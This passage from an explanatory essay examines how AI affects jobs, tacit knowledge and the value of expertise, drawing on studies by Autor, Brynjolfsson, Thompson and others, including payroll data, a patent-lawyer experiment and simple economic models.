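Machines were cracking eggs in food factories long before 2014. A conveyor presents every egg in the same position, much as a car plant does with windshields. Autor's task was to crack an egg over a mixing bowl in any kitchen, which is harder to learn from examples because a video shows how the cook's hand moves but not how hard the fingers press. Organizing a closet is harder still, since each closet contains different things and the owner may not be able to explain what counts as tidy.

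Several economists have tried to predict which tasks AI will reach by scoring written descriptions of them. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had language models score about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database on four factors:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task, on the theory that evolution has had little time to perfect the skills in which people differ most
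- how much digital training data exists
- how much tacit knowledge the task needs
- how far the brain's evolved design gives it an advantage over a neural network

Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Readers of Autor's 2014 paper would have expected nearly the opposite for managers, whose abstract work was supposed to be safe. The result for manual work roughly matches his view.

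Schaal's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index that also used a language model as a rater, and different models mostly give similar scores. The method is therefore consistent, but models trained on similar text could easily make the same errors about work such as plumbing. Indices from before large language models hardly correlate with the newer ones, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of them.

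### Young workers and codified knowledge

American payroll data suggest that young workers have more to lose than experienced ones, even if machines can now pick up the tacit skills that come with experience. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

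When the economists first published these findings in 2025, they suggested that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. In the August 2026 version, they keep this explanation as one possibility and test it. They scored each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

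The authors call this evidence "purely suggestive". When they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the pattern for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant, while the pattern for tacit knowledge still is. Neither test includes a measure of AI, and employment of experienced people might have grown in jobs that require experience for reasons unrelated to computers.

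Education also matters for the main finding. The table shows how employment changed among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, after the researchers adjusted for rival explanations.

| Adjustment | Relative change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
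| All of these together | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Rising interest rates explain almost nothing here, and remote work explains little, although another team using online profiles and job advertisements found that remote work mattered much more. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and the payroll data can't show why. The pandemic may have damaged the schooling of recent graduates, in which case the unadjusted estimate overstates AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing exactly what colleges teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of that effect.

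There are two other reasons for caution. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 reversed that boom. The decline looks much smaller in government data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 13 points in the ADP sample.

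On the other hand, the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which one would not expect if interest rates or remote work were the cause. The slowdown also comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from more people leaving, and this is what one would expect if firms now need fewer beginners. The call-centre study is compatible with this, since a tool that brings a new agent up to standard in two months could lead a company to hire more novices or to manage with fewer staff. The researchers had no data on which the company did.

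### Knowledge that leaves a record

Autor has since argued that AI is good at acquiring tacit knowledge, which seems to contradict the payroll study's explanation. Brynjolfsson co-wrote that study, but he and his co-authors wrote in the call centre study that machine learning lets computers do tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "tacit knowledge". The payroll study measures it by how much experience a job requires, so its measure, unlike Polanyi's definition, covers anything people learn at work, including much that they could write down.

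Whether knowledge leaves a record may better separate the tasks machines can learn from those they can't. Support agents learn on the job how to calm an angry customer, and few could state the rules for doing it, so the skill is tacit by either definition. The tool could still learn it because the company had kept the chats and knew how they ended. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse may be no harder to put into words, but much of what the nurse notices is never recorded in the patient's file.

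The call-centre results offer a rough test of whether the tool depends on recorded examples. If it does, it should help least where examples are few, and it made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. It shortened chats by about 10% on the most common problems, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. According to the researchers, the effect peaked in the middle because agents already handle common problems well, while the rarest give the tool too little to learn from. The differences are small but consistent with a dependence on recorded examples.

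Schaal's index treats training data and tacit knowledge as separate factors, which seems right, though in his scores tacit knowledge is negatively correlated with the other three factors. If tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge also tend to have little training data, the two explanations will often make the same prediction. We can distinguish them by looking at tasks that have plenty of both, like the support agent's, where training data seems to matter more.

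A record of past decisions isn't enough to train a machine if nobody knows which ones were mistakes, as with promotions. But a program can sometimes generate its own record by trial and feedback, without data from people at work. Firms can also start recording what they used to ignore. Cars with cameras add to the record of driving, and a company could film its repair technicians or put sensors in their gloves. The set of tasks machines can learn can therefore grow, just as the set of routine tasks grew when firms rebuilt their workplaces.

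Machines could also become less able to do these tasks. The best support agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top agents contribute fewer original solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from when new problems come up. They found no decline in the tool's quality during the period they studied.

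## Autor's later view: AI acquires tacit knowledge and changes what expertise is worth

### From "vast uncertainty" to "arguably overcome"

In a 2022 paper whose subtitle ends in "vast uncertainty", Autor reviewed how economists' thinking about technology and jobs had changed over several decades. According to Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, he thought AI could affect work and wages in so many ways that economists would need new frameworks. He did not expect a future without jobs.

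Autor was more definite two years later in a Noema essay, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). He wrote that older computers followed routine procedures almost faultlessly but could not master tasks that need tacit knowledge, and that AI's abilities are "precisely the inverse". He described AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" but "not trustworthy with facts and numbers", and said it did not follow rules. He compared a conventional program to a classical musician who plays only the notes on the page, and AI to a jazz musician.

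Autor's point about rules has dated badly. A language model can now do arithmetic by writing and running a conventional program, which follows rules exactly. AI systems have also proved hard theorems. His warning about facts has held up better, because models still present falsehoods as fact. His statement that the leading technology companies had failed to deliver driverless cars is also out of date. But he used that example to argue that robots were a long way from installing a fuse box or catheterising a patient, and that still looks right.

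In December 2025, Autor and Neil Thompson, also of MIT, wrote in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox" because it can generalise from examples and acquire abilities that nobody engineered. They use "learn" to mean only that a program accurately predicts the consequences of rules it has never seen. Their claim is therefore that machines can do the tasks, even if nobody can state the rules.

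They illustrate the change with medical diagnosis. An older system that used ten variables could never detect that an eleventh mattered, but a modern one can, provided someone recorded it.

### Sharing out expert decisions

Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competence that a particular task requires. Expertise earns a premium only if the task needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers earned nearly four times as much, because hardly any guards could do the controllers' job, while almost any controller could work as a crossing guard.

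In the Noema essay, Autor argued that AI could reverse the effect of earlier computers, which had favoured professionals over skilled office and factory workers. If AI supports judgement, more workers could take on decisions that doctors, lawyers and software engineers now make. Medical, legal and software services would become cheaper, and there would be more good middle-wage jobs. He called this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", because the outcome depends on how people choose to use the technology.

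Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, has little to do with AI. Nurse practitioners in the United States are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could once do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. In the 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors set up training programmes and a certification system, then fought the American Medical Association over what nurses could legally do. Electronic records helped later.

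The example of nurse practitioners shows that a profession can share high-stakes decisions with other workers who are still paid well. But their pay is high partly because licensing and the required master's degree keep them scarce. The example is also weak evidence about workers without degrees, whose jobs Autor hoped AI would improve.

Autor doesn't think AI can entirely replace training for people. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house with the help of a YouTube video, and discovering halfway through that his fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video. An electrician could cope with the difference, but Autor might electrocute himself. He thinks AI will likewise help people who already have foundational knowledge, and will be dangerous for those who don't.

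### Writing and radiology

Autor cited several experiments as a proof of concept, including the call-centre study. In another, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Average time fell from 27 minutes to 17 and the average grade rose from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 7, with the weakest writers improving most.

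Autor took this to mean that AI supplemented people's expertise, since they still had to apply their judgement to the final text, but Noy and Zhang's own evidence suggests otherwise. In the pages of their paper that Autor reproduces in his March 2026 lecture, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting the chatbot's first output unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Graders gave unedited output equally good marks, so the editing didn't help. The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed largely because both were submitting ChatGPT's work. Noy and Zhang thought it was unclear whether this pointed to AI displacing workers or helping them.

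Autor's account of an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors is more cautious. The researchers randomly gave professional radiologists an AI tool whose predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors, yet the doctors' diagnoses did not improve. The doctors often overrode the tool's confident predictions, and followed its uncertain ones when their own judgement was better. Autor concluded that doctors need training to work with AI. A hospital manager could just as reasonably conclude that the AI should read some scans alone. Which of them is right depends on whether trained radiologists using AI can outperform the AI alone, which the experiment doesn't show.

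### The patent experiment

An AI assistant can improve someone's work without teaching them anything. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for about three months to separate improvements in their work from learning. A patent's claims define what it protects, and lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that will stand up in court.

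The most detailed account of the method is a Korean summary, 박정환 (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the 133 patent lawyers InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, give feedback and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without it. After about 10 days and again after about 90, both groups drafted part of a patent from an imaginary inventor's notes. At the end, everyone also corrected a draft with planted errors, without using AI. Two patent attorneys from another firm graded each piece without knowing who had used the tool.

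The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among the lawyers without the tool. An effect of 0.34 corresponds to about 10 percentile places.

| Task | Lawyers with the tool | Lawyers without it | Effect on average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting with AI, day 10 | 70 | 35 | +0.34 |
| Drafting with AI, day 90 | 67 | 31 | +0.38 |
| Correcting without AI, seven or more years' experience | 45 | 22 | +0.45 |
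| Correcting without AI, less than seven years' experience | 17 | 7 | no gain |

With the tool, junior lawyers' drafts improved more than senior lawyers'. But when juniors had to correct a draft without it, those who had used the tool for three months did no better on average than those who had not. The tool users' scores also varied more, with more strong and more weak results (Autor and Rodchenko 2026, *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Google Research). Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people with "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

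This goes further than the data allow. With 17 juniors in one group and 7 in the other, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors without the experiment detecting it. The margin for the seniors is about 0.5, slightly more than their estimated gain, although the paper's statistical adjustments may reduce it. The comparison group is small partly because the researchers gave the tool to twice as many lawyers as they left without it. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), gives "Google product user acquisition goals" as one reason for this. Google also paid for the study and employed all six of Autor's co-authors. The finding about drafts is more secure because it rests on about 100 lawyers and appeared in both rounds.

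The correcting task tests explicit knowledge as well as tacit judgement. Patent lawyers look out for what they call "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow a claim. A junior could learn these from a list. It is much harder to write down how broad a claim can be before a court will reject it. A score that combines both kinds of knowledge can't show which one the senior lawyers improved in.

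Experience doesn't always protect people's skills. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had an AI tool that flags precancerous growths, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. After the tool was introduced, they found growths significantly less often when they worked without it. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. But it makes some sense that the doctors' results differed from the patent lawyers', because the colonoscopy tool searched for growths for the doctors, while InFlow gave the lawyers text that they still had to judge.

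### How novices would learn

If AI does the simple work, beginners may lose the practice through which they acquire tacit knowledge. In the March 2026 lecture, Autor asked whether people can gain judgement without the "grunt work", and called the problem an "experience Catch-22". A reply to him in Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* extends the worry to senior scientists, doctors and judges. It agrees with his argument that high-level judgement would stay essential, but adds that people develop it through "productive struggle", so a profession that automates its early work may later run short of experts.

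Autor and Thompson are more optimistic. Firms can't all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, so if experts remain valuable, someone will find a way to train them. Medical residencies, apprenticeships, legal clerkships and flight simulators already train people outside ordinary employment.

This may well work in the long run, but each firm would prefer its rivals to pay for the training, because trained workers can leave. Regulators require supervised practice in medicine and aviation, but not in most office jobs. A shortage of experts could take ten years to appear, and by then the people who should have trained the next generation may have retired.

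### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor's 2014 argument was mainly about how much of a job a computer could do. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Thompson argue that it also matters which tasks the computer does. If it takes over a job's easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment tends to rise and wages tend to fall.

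In their model, workers have to perform every task in their job that a machine doesn't do. Each task requires a level of expertise, and a more expert worker can do everything that a less expert one can. A worker with expertise e can do a job whose hardest task is at level φ if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

where I is the level of the hardest task that machines can do. Every job also contains some generic tasks that anyone can do and no machine can.

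In this invented example, a stockroom clerk carries boxes (level 0) and works out prices (level 2). An accounts clerk opens the post (level 0), adds up entries (level 2) and traces discrepancies (level 7). Of 100 workers, 50 have expertise 0, 30 have expertise 2 and 20 have expertise 7. A company then introduces software that can do calculations up to level 3.

| | Stockroom clerk | Accounts clerk |
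|---|---|---|
| Average level of the human tasks, before | 1 | 3 |
| Average level of the human tasks, after | 0 | 3.5 |
| Workers who can do the job, before | 50 | 20 |
| Workers who can do the job, after | 100 | 20 |

Each job loses one task at the same level. The stockroom clerk loses the hardest task, so anyone can now do the job and the clerks lose their premium. The accounts clerk loses a chore, so the 20 qualified workers can spend more time on discrepancies. Nobody new can compete with them, so their pay rises as long as demand holds up, which the model assumes.

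The number of people who can do the accounts job stays at 20, although Autor and Thompson write that rising requirements shrink the pool of qualified workers. In their model, employment falls only relative to other jobs. An absolute fall is easier to explain if, before the software, an office could employ some clerks who only added up entries. The model rules this out because it assumes that every clerk does every task.

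### The record of 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared 303 American occupations in 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in official task descriptions, on the theory that experts develop precise terms for things other people rarely discuss. Rare, specialised words raise a task's score and common words lower it. In the slides for a March 2026 lecture, *Expertise*, "makes beds" scores −10.93 and operating punchcard machines scores 11.31.

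The measure picks up jargon as well as skill. Singing a cappella scores 11.25, while monitoring the arrival, refuelling and departure of aircraft scores only 4.15. The measure also seems likely to miss much tacit knowledge, because some difficult skills, such as a nurse's ability to calm a frightened patient, are easy to describe in everyday words.

Even so, occupations with higher scores tend to pay more. Autor and Thompson write that wages are 16% to 31% higher in occupations that require one standard deviation more expertise, even after they control for education. Their slides, however, give those figures without controls, and about 14% for 1980 and 17% for 2018 with them. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that lost tasks tended to lose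 both jobs and pay.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did plenty of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. Autor's earlier theory would have predicted similar outcomes for both. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from the accounting clerks, leaving them the difficult reconciliations, while scanners and stock-management systems took over tracking and pricing from the inventory clerks, leaving them mostly counting and shelving.

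Online shopping must also have created many warehouse jobs, but higher demand alone would normally push wages up. The fall in inventory clerks' pay therefore suggests that more people could do the work. The rise in accounting clerks' pay is harder to interpret, because the average would rise if the least skilled and worst-paid clerks left, even if nobody who stayed got a raise.

The framework helps explain why wages in routine occupations often rose as computers took over their tasks, a question the 2014 argument left open. It also exposes a tension in Autor's hopes for the middle class, because if AI lets many more people make expert decisions, those decisions become less scarce and therefore less well paid. Autor and Thompson accept this for medicine, where they expect doctors' wages may fall as nurse practitioners take on more diagnosis. Nurses could still gain a great deal, but only as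 long as AI doesn't make their training unnecessary as well.

They expect AI to take over senior programmers' chores and junior programmers' most expert work. Entry-level pay should then fall, but employment could rise as people with less technical skill enter the field. So far, however, the payroll data show employment of young workers falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. One possible reason is that when AI takes over most of a beginner's tasks, too few remain to make up a job.

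### When no task needs a person

The expertise framework assumes that some tasks still need people. In the March 2026 lecture on AI, Autor also considers what happens if none do. While some tasks remain, he writes output as

Y = Q^(1−α) × l^α

(simplified here to one group of workers), where Q is the amount of computing, l is labour and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. An extra worker then adds

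αY/l

to output, and in a competitive market this is roughly the wage. If α is 0.2 and computing grows tenfold, output grows about 6.3-fold, and so does the wage. People are the bottleneck, so more computing makes each of them more valuable. In 2014, Polanyi's paradox was Autor's main reason for thinking that such tasks would remain.

The wage can still fall during the transition. If α drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while output grows by half, the wage falls by a quarter.

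If computers can do everything, the formula becomes

Y = A × (Q + κl)

where A is the output from one unit of computing and κ is the amount of computing needed to replace one worker. An extra worker now adds A × κ, however large the economy becomes. People can still find work, but their pay depends on how much computing they save, and a more efficient program that halves κ would halve it. As computing grows, labour's share of income approaches zero.

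Much therefore depends on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do. Autor presents a calculation by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks substitute for one another less easily than in his own formula. Even infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would raise total output by only about 2%, because the rest of the economy would still limit it. If some tasks always require people, labour's share of income in their model eventually approaches 100%.

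Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They fear democracy might not survive long if most citizens had no work to sell. Labour now receives about 60% of value added in industrialised countries, and they think a steep fall in that share could cause a crisis well before machines can do everything.
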